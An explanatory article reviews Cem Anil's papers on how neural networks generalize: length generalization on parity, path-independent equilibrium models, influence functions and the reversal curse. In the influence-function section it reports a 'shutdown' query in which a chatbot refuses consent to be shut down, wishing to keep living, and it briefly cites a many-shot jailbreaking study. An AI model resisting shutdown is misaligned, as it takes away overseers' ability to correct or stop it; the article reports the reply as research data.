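# Cem Anil's research on how neural networks generalize beyond their training

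## Who Cem Anil is and what it means to generalize beyond training

Cem Anil is a machine-learning researcher. Several of Anil's papers are about how neural networks behave on inputs unlike their training data. Anil earned a PhD in computer science at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, under Roger Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton. As of February 2026, Anil was a research scientist on the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Anil's stated interests are the robustness and generalization patterns of large language models, and scaling laws that could forecast the development of dangerous capabilities. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how one quantity changes as another grows, such as how a model's error changes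 as the model gets larger.

Anil came to language models fairly late. The résumé that Anil (2023) posted lists a first degree in engineering science with a specialty in robotics, and a year at the chip maker NVIDIA, where part of the work was training object detectors with randomized synthetic images. Around the start of the PhD in 2019, Anil published papers on networks with a hard cap on how fast their output can change as the input changes, which makes them harder to fool with small alterations. Anil also worked on a 2021 project that trained networks to act as voting rules and tested them on elections unlike the training ones, including larger elections. This was a small version of the generalization question Anil later studied in language models. In 2021 and 2022, Anil was a student researcher on Google's Blueshift team under Behnam Neyshabur, where Anil led a study of whether language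 models can solve problems longer than those they learned from, and contributed to Minerva, a language model for quantitative problems in mathematics and science.

### The five papers and Anil's part in them

The line of work on generalization consists of five papers from 2022 to 2024. Calling them a research program is an interpretation, because they came out of separate projects at a university and two companies, and Anil did not publish them as parts of one plan. Still, Grosse co-authored four of the five, and the most recent papers cite the older ones.

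How much of each result should be credited to Anil also varies a good deal from paper to paper. Anil is the first of ten authors on *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which reports the Google study. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022), from later that year, examines when a network can use extra computation effectively on harder problems. Anil shares first authorship of that paper equally with Ashwini Pokle and Kaiqu Liang.

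At Anthropic, Anil worked in larger teams. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) estimated which training texts most affect a given output of a model. It names three of its 17 authors, Grosse, Juhan Bae and Anil, as equal core research contributors. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists Anil first of 34 authors on *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), which measured how a model's behavior shifts as the number of examples in its prompt grows into the hundreds.

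The description "Anil's research" fits the remaining paper least well. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can sometimes work out a fact that no single training document states. Anil is fifth of seven authors, and his role was much smaller than a first author's. The paper's note on contributions credits Owain Evans with the initial idea and the experimental method, and Anil with advice on the project's direction and one concrete suggestion, which was to write the prompts as short Python programs that import a variable with an uninformative name. The team used the Python format for all but one of its tasks after seeing better performance in early trials.

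### Inside and outside the training distribution

A training distribution is the process that generates a model's training examples, including how often each kind of example appears. A model generalizes *in distribution* when it does well on new examples from the same process. *Out-of-distribution generalization* means doing well on inputs that differ systematically from the training data.

One small task is enough to show the difference, and versions of it run through Anil's two papers from 2022. A coin lies heads up. A list of people follows, and each person either turns the coin over or leaves it alone. Which side is up at the end? Write 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and let *x* be 1 for a person who flips and 0 for a person who doesn't. The side after person *t* is then

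s_t = (s_{t−1} + x_t) mod 2

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by two. The final side depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. Computer scientists call this property parity.

Suppose every story in the training data has between one and four people. There are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 possible patterns of flipping and not flipping. A new four-person story with unfamiliar names is in distribution, and a model could get it right by memorizing all 30 patterns. A story with 20 people is out of distribution. It has 1,048,576 possible patterns, which a model trained only on short stories can't have memorized, so the model needs a rule that also works for longer stories.

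More than one rule fits the short stories. A model might follow the coin from person to person, turning it over at each flip. Or it might count the flips and look up the answer in a table, where zero is heads, one is tails, and so on up to four. Both rules give the right answer for every story with up to four people, so testing within the training range can't distinguish them. But the table has no entry for five flips, so a model using it would have to guess on longer stories. In their study of length, Anil and colleagues found signs that networks learn something like the counting rule.

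"Differ systematically" also doesn't specify what has to differ. A story with 30 people and two flips is long if length is measured in people but short if it is measured in flips, and it may be easy or hard for a model depending on which count the model's rule uses. So a claim that a model generalizes out of distribution is very little use without a description of how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

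Generalizing beyond training means different things across the five papers. Length generalization is solving longer instances of a problem after learning from shorter ones. One reason Anil and colleagues give for studying it is that long examples are rare in a large archive of formal proofs and in a well-known set of mathematics problems with solutions, so training data becomes scarce at about the point where the problems get difficult. Upwards generalization, the subject of the path-independence paper, is solving harder instances than those seen in training, often by using more computation. In both cases the task stays the same while its instances get bigger or harder, but in *Connecting the Dots* the task itself changes. For example, one model trains only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, then has to answer what people eat in the unnamed city. Treutlein and colleagues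 themselves draw this contrast with the two older papers.

### Three ways a model can come to handle a new case

If a language model cannot yet do the coin problem, there are three things to try: changing its weights, putting examples in its prompt, or letting it compute for longer before it answers.

A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them in many small steps, each making the right output on some examples slightly more likely. *Finetuning* is further training of an already trained model on a narrower dataset. For the coin problem, this means collecting many stories with their right answers and adjusting the weights until the model answers reliably. The length study finetuned several sizes of LaMDA, a Google language model already trained on ordinary text, for about 20,000 steps each on a million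 strings of ones and zeros, which pose the same puzzle without the story. A finetuned model answers a new question without being shown examples first. The change to the weights lasts and affects everything the model does afterwards. It is also hard to inspect, because one cannot tell from billions of numbers whether the model has learned the person-by-person rule or the table.

*In-context learning* does not change the model's weights. The user puts a few solved stories into the prompt and adds an unsolved one at the end, and the model picks up the task from the examples. (Researchers also call this few-shot prompting, where a "shot" is one example.) The model loses the skill when the examples are removed. Its ability to learn this way comes from its original training, which included a great deal of English. Anil and colleagues therefore rewrote their strings of digits as English sentences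 about named people flipping a coin, so that the model could use more of that training. A typical prompt had four solved stories about four people each, followed by a new story about six.

Researchers can often give a model the same evidence through either finetuning or its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues finetuned models on thousands of short documents and, for comparison, pasted up to 200 such documents into the prompt of a model they had not finetuned. The results were quite different, so in-context learning can't simply replace finetuning, at least on their tasks.

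Computing for longer can also help. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each word or piece of a word. If it has to name the final side of the coin immediately, it has the same number of layers to work with whether the story has four people or 20. With a *scratchpad*, also called chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. If Ana flips, Ben doesn't, Carla flips and Dev flips, the model writes that the coin is tails after Ana, still tails after Ben, heads after Carla and tails after Dev. The number of steps grows with the story, and because each written line becomes part of the input for the next one, the model only has to combine the last recorded side with one more person's action at each step.

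The content of the scratchpad matters as well as its length. An earlier study of chain of thought also used a coin problem, but its written steps were to add up the flips and then determine whether the total was odd or even, and it used at most four flips. Anil and colleagues wrote a separate line for each person, which keeps every step equally simple however long the list gets, and tested stories of up to 20 flips.

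A network can also do extra computation without writing anything out. The networks in the path-independence paper are equilibrium models, which repeatedly apply one learned function to their internal state and output the state they settle into. One of the paper's tasks is the coin problem in digits, where the network reads a string of ones and zeros and reports the side of the coin after every position. Anil and colleagues trained on 10,000 strings of 32 digits and tested on strings of other lengths. Running the function more times gives the network more computation on a harder string, without changing the weights or adding examples to the prompt.

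Unlike the other two methods, more computation gives a model no new information about the task. A model that doesn't know what flipping does to a coin gains nothing from a longer scratchpad. It also has to learn to write useful steps, either from finetuning on worked solutions or from worked solutions in the prompt. In practice, then, the three methods are used together, and the length study compared six combinations of finetuning, prompting and scratchpad. The choice of combination mattered a great deal. Finetuned models did badly on problems longer than their training ones, even with a scratchpad, while a large model that had only seen a few worked examples in its prompt got much further on the coin problem. It is therefore more precise to ask which ways of learning carry over to which new cases than to ask whether a model can generalize, and all five papers bear on that more precise question.

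Someone deciding whether to trust a model would also like to know in advance how well it will handle new cases. The usual check is to hold back some examples from the training distribution and test the model on those. Earlier research had found that in many tasks a model's loss on these examples (a measure of its error) is a good guide to its performance elsewhere. On parity, however, Anil and colleagues found that networks with the same design, the same data and about the same loss within the training range performed very differently on other lengths. These networks differed only in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the weights is. The later papers examine several other possible measures, including whether a network reaches the same internal state from different starting points, which training texts influenced an output, and whether results with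 a few examples in the prompt follow a curve that can be extended to hundreds.

Much of the progress in language models has come from making them larger, but size doesn't seem to improve generalization in every way. In the length study, finetuned models with 244 million and 64 billion weights failed on longer problems in much the same way. But Grosse and colleagues compared models with 810 million and 52 billion weights and found that the larger one's outputs depended more on training texts that shared a theme with the prompt, and less on texts that only shared its words.

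## Solving longer and harder problems than those seen in training

To measure length the same way across very different tasks, Anil and colleagues describe a problem as a starting state and a list of operations to apply to it in order. The problem's length is the number of times the state changes between the start and the answer. This description fits running a computer program, checking a proof, or tracking a coin as people take turns flipping it or leaving it alone. Some operations don't change the state, as when a person leaves the coin alone. For transformers, the number of people who flipped the coin mattered more than the total number of people.

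The other task in the length study uses short Python programs. Each line sets a variable to true or false, often by combining variables from earlier lines, and the model has to state the value of the variable on the last line. Going through the program line by line and tracking every variable solves the task for programs of any length.

### Finetuned models learned to count

Anil and colleagues finetuned four LaMDA models, with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion weights, on programs of 3 to 8 lines. All four were nearly perfect on programs of that length. In tests of up to 19 lines, accuracy fell rapidly beyond 8 lines whatever the size of the model. As a baseline, the team also trained a model on programs with their lines shuffled, which makes it impossible to execute them in sequence. This model did about as well on long programs as those trained on correctly ordered lines,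 so the finetuned models were probably not executing the long programs at all.

Parity gave the same picture, with tests on strings of up to 40 bits. The paper is inconsistent about the training strings in this experiment: the main text gives lengths of 10 to 21 bits and the appendix gives 3 to 20. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since strings of more than 21 bits are out of range on either account. (A range of 10 to 20 also appears in the paper, but it is a number of ones, and it belongs to a separate experiment.)

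That separate experiment is the most informative in the study. Longer strings have more symbols, in unfamiliar positions, and usually more ones, so Anil and colleagues fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. They trained networks on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested them on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and no better than chance outside it. The networks tended to give one answer when ones heavily outnumbered zeros and the other when zeros heavily outnumbered ones. A network that always answers "odd" for strings with mostly ones is right at 21 and 23 ones and wrong at 22 and 24, so its accuracy swings between almost 100% and 0% and averages out to chance.

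The counting rule from the coin example, a shortcut that works only for familiar counts, would explain this. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can combine information from the whole string at once, which makes the number of ones easy to estimate. Anil and colleagues inferred this explanation from the pattern of errors and did not look for the count inside the network, but an experiment on the program task supports it. They measured the longest chain of dependencies leading to the variable in question. A model trained on shorter programs handled 20-line programs well if this chain was short, and accuracy depended much more on the chain's length than on the number of lines. These models therefore generalized to programs with more lines, but not to programs that required many steps in a row.

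The shortcut also explains why loss within the training range was such a poor guide to performance on other lengths, since counting and following the coin step by step give the same answers within that range. Larger learning rates gave the best results on other lengths, but researchers could only learn this by testing on those lengths.

Later theory fits the counting explanation well. Much of it uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. Earlier work, described in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026), showed that an idealized transformer learner eventually generalizes to every length on exactly the problems that C-RASP can express. Majority, deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, is one of these problems because comparing the two counts solves it. Parity isn't, because comparing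 counts doesn't reveal whether a count is odd, so counting is only a shortcut for it. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on strings of 8 to 32 bits and tested them on up to 256. Some of them solved majority at every length tested, but none solved parity.

Parity is therefore an unusually hard test, and the 2022 results on it shouldn't be taken to represent length generalization as a whole. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch often can't learn parity even within the training range. Five networks trained on 65,536 examples of 8 bits each got only 50% to 59% of those examples right. This is likely because changing any single bit changes the answer, which makes a good solution hard to find through training. The finetuned LaMDA models did learn parity within the training range, but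 failed to generalize to longer inputs.

The finding that scale doesn't help has held up better. Yang and colleagues cite it among several results suggesting that length generalization doesn't follow the scaling laws that predict a model's loss. They also prove that no general procedure can calculate how long the training examples must be to guarantee success on all lengths, even for a perfect learner that sees every string up to that length. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, which includes those on real computers, a sufficient length can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program the model has to learn.

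These are worst cases, however, and particular tasks can be much easier. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) derived explicit bounds for simplified one- and two-layer transformers. These models generalize once the training strings are long enough to reproduce the internal behavior that longer strings require. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and Schwarzschild, 2025) found that a model trained on short examples of one task could handle longer ones if it also trained on long examples of a related task. The 2022 study is therefore best read as showing that ordinary finetuning on short examples fails and that using a bigger model doesn't fix this.

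### Why written steps helped in prompts but not in finetuning

The models that Anil and colleagues finetuned to write a scratchpad for parity still failed on strings longer than those in training, even though a scratchpad should remove the need for a shortcut.

The team checked two technical explanations. A model trained on short strings has not been trained on long distances between symbols, and it may also have learned to end its output too early. Padding every input and scratchpad to the same total length dealt with both problems and helped, but large errors remained. Oddly, on overlong strings the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they did perfectly well on short strings, and they seemed to be using the wrong symbols.

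To test this, the team hid the distractors, which are all the symbols the current step doesn't need. Suppose the input is 1 1 0 1 1 and the model has already written 1 0 0. To write the next bit, it needs only the fourth input bit, which is 1, and the last bit it wrote, which is 0. With everything else hidden, the models generalized perfectly to longer strings. Irrelevant input bits hurt performance more than old scratchpad bits did. The experiment explains the failure well but does little to fix it, because the researchers had to pick out the relevant symbols by hand, which the models couldn't do themselves.

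By contrast, a 128-billion-weight LaMDA model given a few short solved coin stories in its prompt, with no finetuning, wrote correctly structured solutions for stories with 20 flips and was right far more often than chance. The model had picked up the form of the solution from the short examples and continued it for more lines.

Finetuning the model on prompts that already contained worked examples improved the coin results further. Its error rate per step then stayed roughly constant as the solution got longer, whereas the rate for models finetuned without examples in the prompt rose abruptly as soon as the problem was longer than the training ones. A constant error rate is much better because accuracy then declines gradually and predictably. If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the answer, it solves about 96% of four-step problems and 82% of 20-step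 problems.

Anil and colleagues concluded that language models can learn some skills better from a prompt than from finetuning, even with unlimited finetuning data. The evidence comes mostly from the coin problem in English. On the Python programs, which the model handled poorly to begin with, adding worked examples to the finetuning made little difference. Prompting's advantage on the coin problem disappeared too when the team used an artificial format that the model handled poorly. Prompting seems to have worked where the model had already learned most of the skill in pretraining. In *Connecting the Dots*, which tested a different kind of task, finetuning worked better than prompting.

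Reasoning models, which write long intermediate solutions before answering, have since greatly strengthened the case for written steps. Altabaa and colleagues gave five pretrained models a description of each task and three solved examples of size 12, with no working shown. None of the models could reliably solve parity at 128 bits when answering immediately. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved most of the tasks up to size 128 with reasoning switched on, including parity. By comparison, going from four-person examples to 20 flips was a notable result in 2022.

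Reasoning models also weaken the old contrast between prompting and training. They learn to write out their steps through further training, often reinforcement learning that rewards successful answers. Changing the weights can evidently teach a model to solve long problems step by step. The training that failed in 2022 was narrower and used short instances of a single task.

### Path independence

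Writing is only one way to spend more computation on a harder problem. The equilibrium models in the path-independence paper do it by repeatedly updating an internal state *z*, with the problem *x* as a fresh input each time:

z_{t+1} = f(x, z_t)

If the state stops changing, it has reached a fixed point, where z = f(x, z). Anil and colleagues wanted to know when repeating the function more times than in training improves the answer, since it doesn't do so automatically.

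They illustrate their answer with two simple rules. The rule x → x + 1 adds one at every step. After ten steps, it gives 10 if it starts from 0 and 19 if it starts from 9. The result depends on the starting value and the number of steps, and running the rule for longer only increases it.

The rule x → (x + 1)/2 halves the distance to 1 at each step. Starting from 0, it gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Starting from 9, it gives 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on. After ten steps the two sequences are at about 0.999 and 1.008, and extra steps bring both closer to 1. The rule is *path independent*, meaning that it reaches the same limiting behavior from any starting state.

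The paper's hypothesis is that a network which has fitted its training data in a path-independent way can make better use of extra iterations than one which has fitted the same data in a path-dependent way. To test it, Anil and colleagues needed a measure of path independence, which they called the Asymptotic Alignment (AA) score. With two mazes, A and B, it works as follows:

1. Start the network's state at zero, run it on maze A for many iterations, and record the final state *a*. Do the same for maze B to get *b*.
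2. Swap the starting points. Run maze A again starting from *b*, and maze B starting from *a*, and record the new final states *a′* and *b′*.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between *a* and *a′*, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Do the same for *b* and *b′*.
4. Average the two cosines.

A score of 1 means the network's final state pointed in the same direction even though the network started from the answer to a different maze. Computing the score doesn't require correct answers, and researchers can compare it between networks because it ignores the overall size of the states.

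Starting from other mazes' final states might miss some bad starting points, so the team also ran an attack, using an optimizer to search for a starting state that would push the network to a different final state. Anil and colleagues report the following results for 13 × 13 mazes, after training on 9 × 9 ones, and for 64-bit prefix sums (the running version of parity), after training on 32-bit ones.

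| Task and network | AA score | Accuracy | AA score under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sums, path dependent | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The gap is large, but each row is a single network, and the networks differed in other ways. The path-independent ones had trained with 32 iterations, against 8 and 15 for the others. In the test they also ran for up to 500 iterations, while the path-dependent ones ran for only 11 or 12, where their accuracy was highest. The table is good evidence that the AA score measures path independence. The stronger evidence that path independence helps comes from the paper's larger comparisons, where the score correlated strongly with accuracy across many networks,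 provided they ran for long enough.

Path independence doesn't require the state to settle, either during training or at test time. One maze network's state was still changing a great deal when its training iterations ran out, yet the network had an AA score of 0.96 and solved 99.88% of 25 × 25 mazes when run for longer. At test time, another network's state ended up cycling through a small loop. Two methods of running that network led to different loops, but it got more than 99.9% of answers right with both.

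### Whether path independence is the cause

A correlation could have other explanations, such as some networks being better trained in general. Anil and colleagues therefore retrained networks in 12 prefix-sum configurations, making one change at a time. The configurations covered two depths and three learning rates, with and without a technique for stabilizing training. Starting half of the training examples from random states raised both the AA score and accuracy, inside and outside the training range, and so did varying the number of iterations at random. Penalizing networks for reaching similar final states from different starting points lowered both.

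These experiments are much stronger evidence than a correlation, but they don't quite isolate path independence. Varying the number of iterations directly trains a network to work at different depths, which is very close to the ability that the test measures. The penalty adds a second training objective that competes with solving the task, which could harm the network in other ways. Random starting states are the most convincing of the three, because they don't involve training the network to run for longer. Some networks trained this way with only six iterations did poorly with six at test time, but with many more they reached perfect accuracy on strings of the training length and nearly perfect accuracy on 64-bit strings.

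Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, came closer to changing one property alone. They studied language models that repeat a block of transformer layers several times before producing each word. In a small looped model, they replaced the part that carries the state from one loop to the next with a single number, ρ, which multiplies the old state. The two simple rules above differ in the same way, since ρ is 1 in x + 1 and ½ in (x + 1)/2. Training used at most 16 loops. With ρ at 0.25, the model's error in predicting text stayed steady beyond 16 loops. With ρ at 1, the state kept growing and the error rose.

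This is evidence that stability plays a causal role in language models too, but it supports only part of the 2022 hypothesis. The stable model didn't get worse with extra loops, which isn't the same as using them to solve harder problems. Stability also differs from path independence, because a stable network can settle into different states depending on where it starts.

### Looped language models

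The 2022 experiments used small networks on puzzles with exact answers, and Anil and colleagues named the narrow range of tasks as a limitation. They found the same correlation in supplementary tests on blurred digits, matrix inversion and a graph task, but none of these involved language. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, later applied the idea to Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion weights. They started the state at random, citing the path-independence paper, fed in the input at every loop, and varied the number of loops during training. Extra loops at test time improved results on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically. In smaller trials, they gave the repeated block the loop number as an input, but this interfered with path independence, and the resulting models couldn't benefit from more loops than they had trained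 with.

Not every looped language model behaves like this. Blayney and colleagues examined four and found that three of them, including Huginn, settled quickly into a stable pattern. The fourth, Ouro, doesn't receive its input again at each loop. Its state kept drifting, and earlier tests had shown that it performed worse beyond its training depth. This agrees with the 2022 argument that a network needs its input at every iteration to be usefully path independent. If the input were supplied only through the starting state, a result that didn't depend on that state couldn't depend on the problem either.

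Whether designers should aim for stable end states is still contested, according to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), and some developers prefer a small, fixed number of loops. The paper also reports that a model trained at a single depth makes its best predictions at that depth, so the flexibility to run for longer involves a trade-off in prediction quality.

A stable end state can also be a wrong answer. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained networks on very hard Sudoku puzzles with at most 16 iterations, then ran them for more than 1,000. Kolter also co-wrote the path-independence paper. Accuracy rose above 99%, versus 2.6% for the best ordinary network without repetition. But on some puzzles, a network could settle into either a correct or an incorrect solution, depending on where it started. More iterations don't help once it has settled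 on the wrong one, so the team also ran each puzzle from many random starting points and selected among the results by how well they had converged. A perfectly path-independent network would gain nothing from this. These results suggest a narrower version of the 2022 hypothesis, in which extra iterations help when the stable states are mostly correct answers and the network can reach them easily.

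Repeating layers also hasn't worked as well as writing out steps, at least in Huginn. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Huginn on school mathematics problems while suppressing its written reasoning. Even with more loops, the model was considerably less accurate than when it could write out its steps.

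## Tracing a model's behavior to its training text

In the experiments on length and iteration, researchers used a network's errors to infer what it had learned. That works for parity, where every answer is either right or wrong, but it's little help with open-ended replies. A chatbot that objects to being shut down may be repeating a passage from its training text, combining many passages, or working out that it can't achieve a goal once it is off. Grosse and colleagues tried to narrow down these explanations by estimating which training texts had made a given output more likely.

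### The influence formula

An influence function estimates how much more or less likely a particular output would be if the training data had contained one more copy of a particular text. Retraining the model for each candidate text would answer this directly, but would take too much computation for a large language model, so an influence function works from the finished model instead. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

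Let θ stand for all of a model's weights and J(θ) for its average loss over N training texts. The classical theory assumes that training has found the weights θ* at which J is lowest. Now add a text *m* with a small weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + εL(m, θ), where L(m, θ) is the loss on *m*. At the new minimum the slope is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(m, θ) = 0

The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, which is a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the best weights move:

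dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(m, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks any movement that would quickly raise the loss on the other training texts and allows more movement where the loss is flat.

To get from weights to behavior, one chooses a measurement f. Grosse and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a completion after a prompt. The chain rule then gives

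influence of m on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ*)

Read from right to left, the formula adjusts the training gradient with the inverse curvature matrix, then compares the result with the query gradient. The score is positive if learning *m* would also make the completion more likely.

A model with a single weight shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose the weight is a guess at ten numbers that average 5, and the loss on each number is half the squared error. The best guess is 5 and the curvature is 1. For an eleventh number, 16, with ε = 1/10, the formula predicts that the best guess will rise by 11/10, to 6.1. The new average is 66/11, or 6. The formula overshoots slightly because it approximates the curved relationship between ε and the best guess with a straight line.

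Each score in the 2023 study is for one added copy of a training passage. Because f is the natural logarithm of the completion's probability, a score of 1 means that the extra copy multiplies that probability by e, about 2.72. A score of 0.1 means that it raises the probability by about 10.5%.

### Adapting the formula to large networks

The derivation assumes a single best set of weights, but in large networks many sets fit the training data about equally well, so H may have no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the loss can still curve downward in some directions. Earlier studies had found that influence scores often poorly matched the results of retraining.

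Grosse and colleagues therefore used a different target, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF), from earlier work by a team that included Grosse and Bae. It starts from the finished model, with weights θˢ, and adjusts them to minimize the sum of three terms:

(average change in outputs on the training data) + εL(m, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

A Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from the loss function, measures the change in outputs. The last term penalizes moving the weights, and the damping λ sets the strength of that penalty. The PBRF describes a model that learns *m* while otherwise changing as little as possible. It is well defined even for a partly trained network, and the influence formula stays the same except that (G + λI)⁻¹ replaces H⁻¹. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which approximates H by treating the model's outputs as a linear function of its weights. G has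 no negative curvature, so adding λ guarantees an inverse.

The PBRF describes the effect of learning a text at the end of training, whereas the original question was about a text that was there from the start. A text that mattered early on, by helping the network form some new internal mechanism, could therefore easily get a low score.

Cost is the other obstacle. A full curvature matrix for 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. EK-FAC, short for Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, makes the inverse affordable as follows:

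1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each has its own, much smaller matrix.
2. Approximate each layer's matrix with two smaller ones, which describe how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹² entries with two sets of 10⁶.
3. Find the principal directions that the two small matrices imply, and measure from actual gradients how much curvature lies along each. This is the eigenvalue correction.
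4. Add λ to each of these values and divide by the result, which does the work of inverting the matrix.

The fitting happens once per model. After that, each query needs one multiplication by the inverse, followed by a dot product with the gradient of every candidate text. Computing those gradients for the whole corpus would still take as much compute as pretraining, so the team computed each gradient once and reused it for dozens of queries. In some experiments they instead preselected 10,000 texts that shared words with the query, which takes less compute but can miss texts related only by theme.

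In tests on small networks and on an 810-million-weight language model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, an older iterative method, with a fraction of the computation. Both did better than comparing gradients without a curvature matrix. The team did not test how well the PBRF itself predicts real training. In *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that more accurate curvature gave more accurate influence scores in small networks that classify images of digits. Most of the error came from the values that EK-FAC's correction adjusts.

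### What the scores showed

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 5 billion tokens. This was only part of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some texts with even higher scores. They also considered only the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's weights, so they missed any influence that runs through attention.

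Many of the queries were replies from an early Anthropic chatbot, which was larger than all four models and had been finetuned. The scores therefore help explain how a pretrained model could come to write such a reply, but not why the chatbot gave that reply instead of another.

Influence was spread very unevenly across training sequences. For most queries, the top 500 scores among 5 million sequences followed a power law, which appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The paper describes some of these tails as having infinite variance, but its formula for the tail implies a finite one. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. This measure is crude because it ignores negative scores, and the team suspected that it understates the concentration.

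No single text had a dominant influence on the model's replies. Across eight queries plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, influence scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A reply of several sentences starts out so improbable that a few texts with scores this small can't account for it, which means the model must have learned it from a great many texts. The method can detect plain copying, since for six famous passages the highest-scoring sequences always contained the passage itself. The team found no clear case of copying in the chatbot's ordinary replies.

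Which texts ranked highest depended heavily on the model's size. In the "shutdown" query, a user tells the chatbot that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The chatbot refuses, saying it would like to go on living and learning. In the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of words with this exchange but little else. One was a news item about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another highly ranked text was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

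Translation tested the same trend more cleanly because it removes nearly all shared words. The team took the English texts that most influenced two English queries and calculated their influence on Korean and Turkish versions of those queries. The influence was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size.

The printed examples call for some caution because the team selected them. By default, it left out texts whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens. These often looked irrelevant, but the team didn't know whether they were errors or real influences. For a few queries, the team chose a lower-ranked text because it was more interesting. But crowdworkers who were told nothing about the experiment read the top texts for seven queries and found most of them relevant.

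### Word order and the reversal curse

For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", the most influential texts consistently mentioned the presidency before the name. To test whether the order mattered, Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training texts and calculated how much influence each would have. They used invented facts, including "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", so that the model would have to learn a new association.

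Rewordings kept a high influence as long as the name came after the office. Deleting the name reduced the influence to almost nothing. Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", reduced it sharply, although the meaning is the same. Deleting the office from this reversed sentence made no further difference. So the remaining influence came from making the name a little more likely in general, not from linking it to the office.

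Translation showed the same effect. The top 100 texts for an English-to-Mandarin query mostly put the English first, and the team reports that swapping the two languages cut the texts' influence at least tenfold. The influence of the one example printed in full fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

Grosse and colleagues suggest a mechanism. A transformer represents the words it has already read starting in its lower layers, and forms its detailed predictions of the next word in its upper layers. Training on a sentence that begins with Zorald Pfaff changes how the lower layers represent the name, but answering the question requires the upper layers to predict it. Since the layers have separate weights, the change in the lower layers doesn't make the upper layers predict the name. If this is right, looped models, which reuse the same layers, might show a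 weaker effect.

At about the same time, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the asymmetry in models' answers. They finetuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model, on facts about fictitious celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each. After training on sentences that gave a description and then a name, the largest model supplied the right name for 96.7% of prompts containing the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of prompts containing the name. After training on sentences that gave the name first, it supplied the right description 50% of the time and the right name 0% of the time, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. When the fact was in the prompt, the same models reversed it almost perfectly, so the failure lies in what training stores in the weights.

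Each study makes up for a weakness of the other. Berglund and colleagues measured answers directly, but after finetuning on artificial data. Grosse and colleagues examined realistic pretraining, but used approximations that hold only near the final weights. They acknowledged that models might still learn to generalize across word orders through nonlinear processes that influence functions don't capture. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare, but that they reduced it by also training on reversed text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, Meta's language model, got 0%. The asymmetry therefore seems to come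 largely from training models only to predict the next word from left to right.

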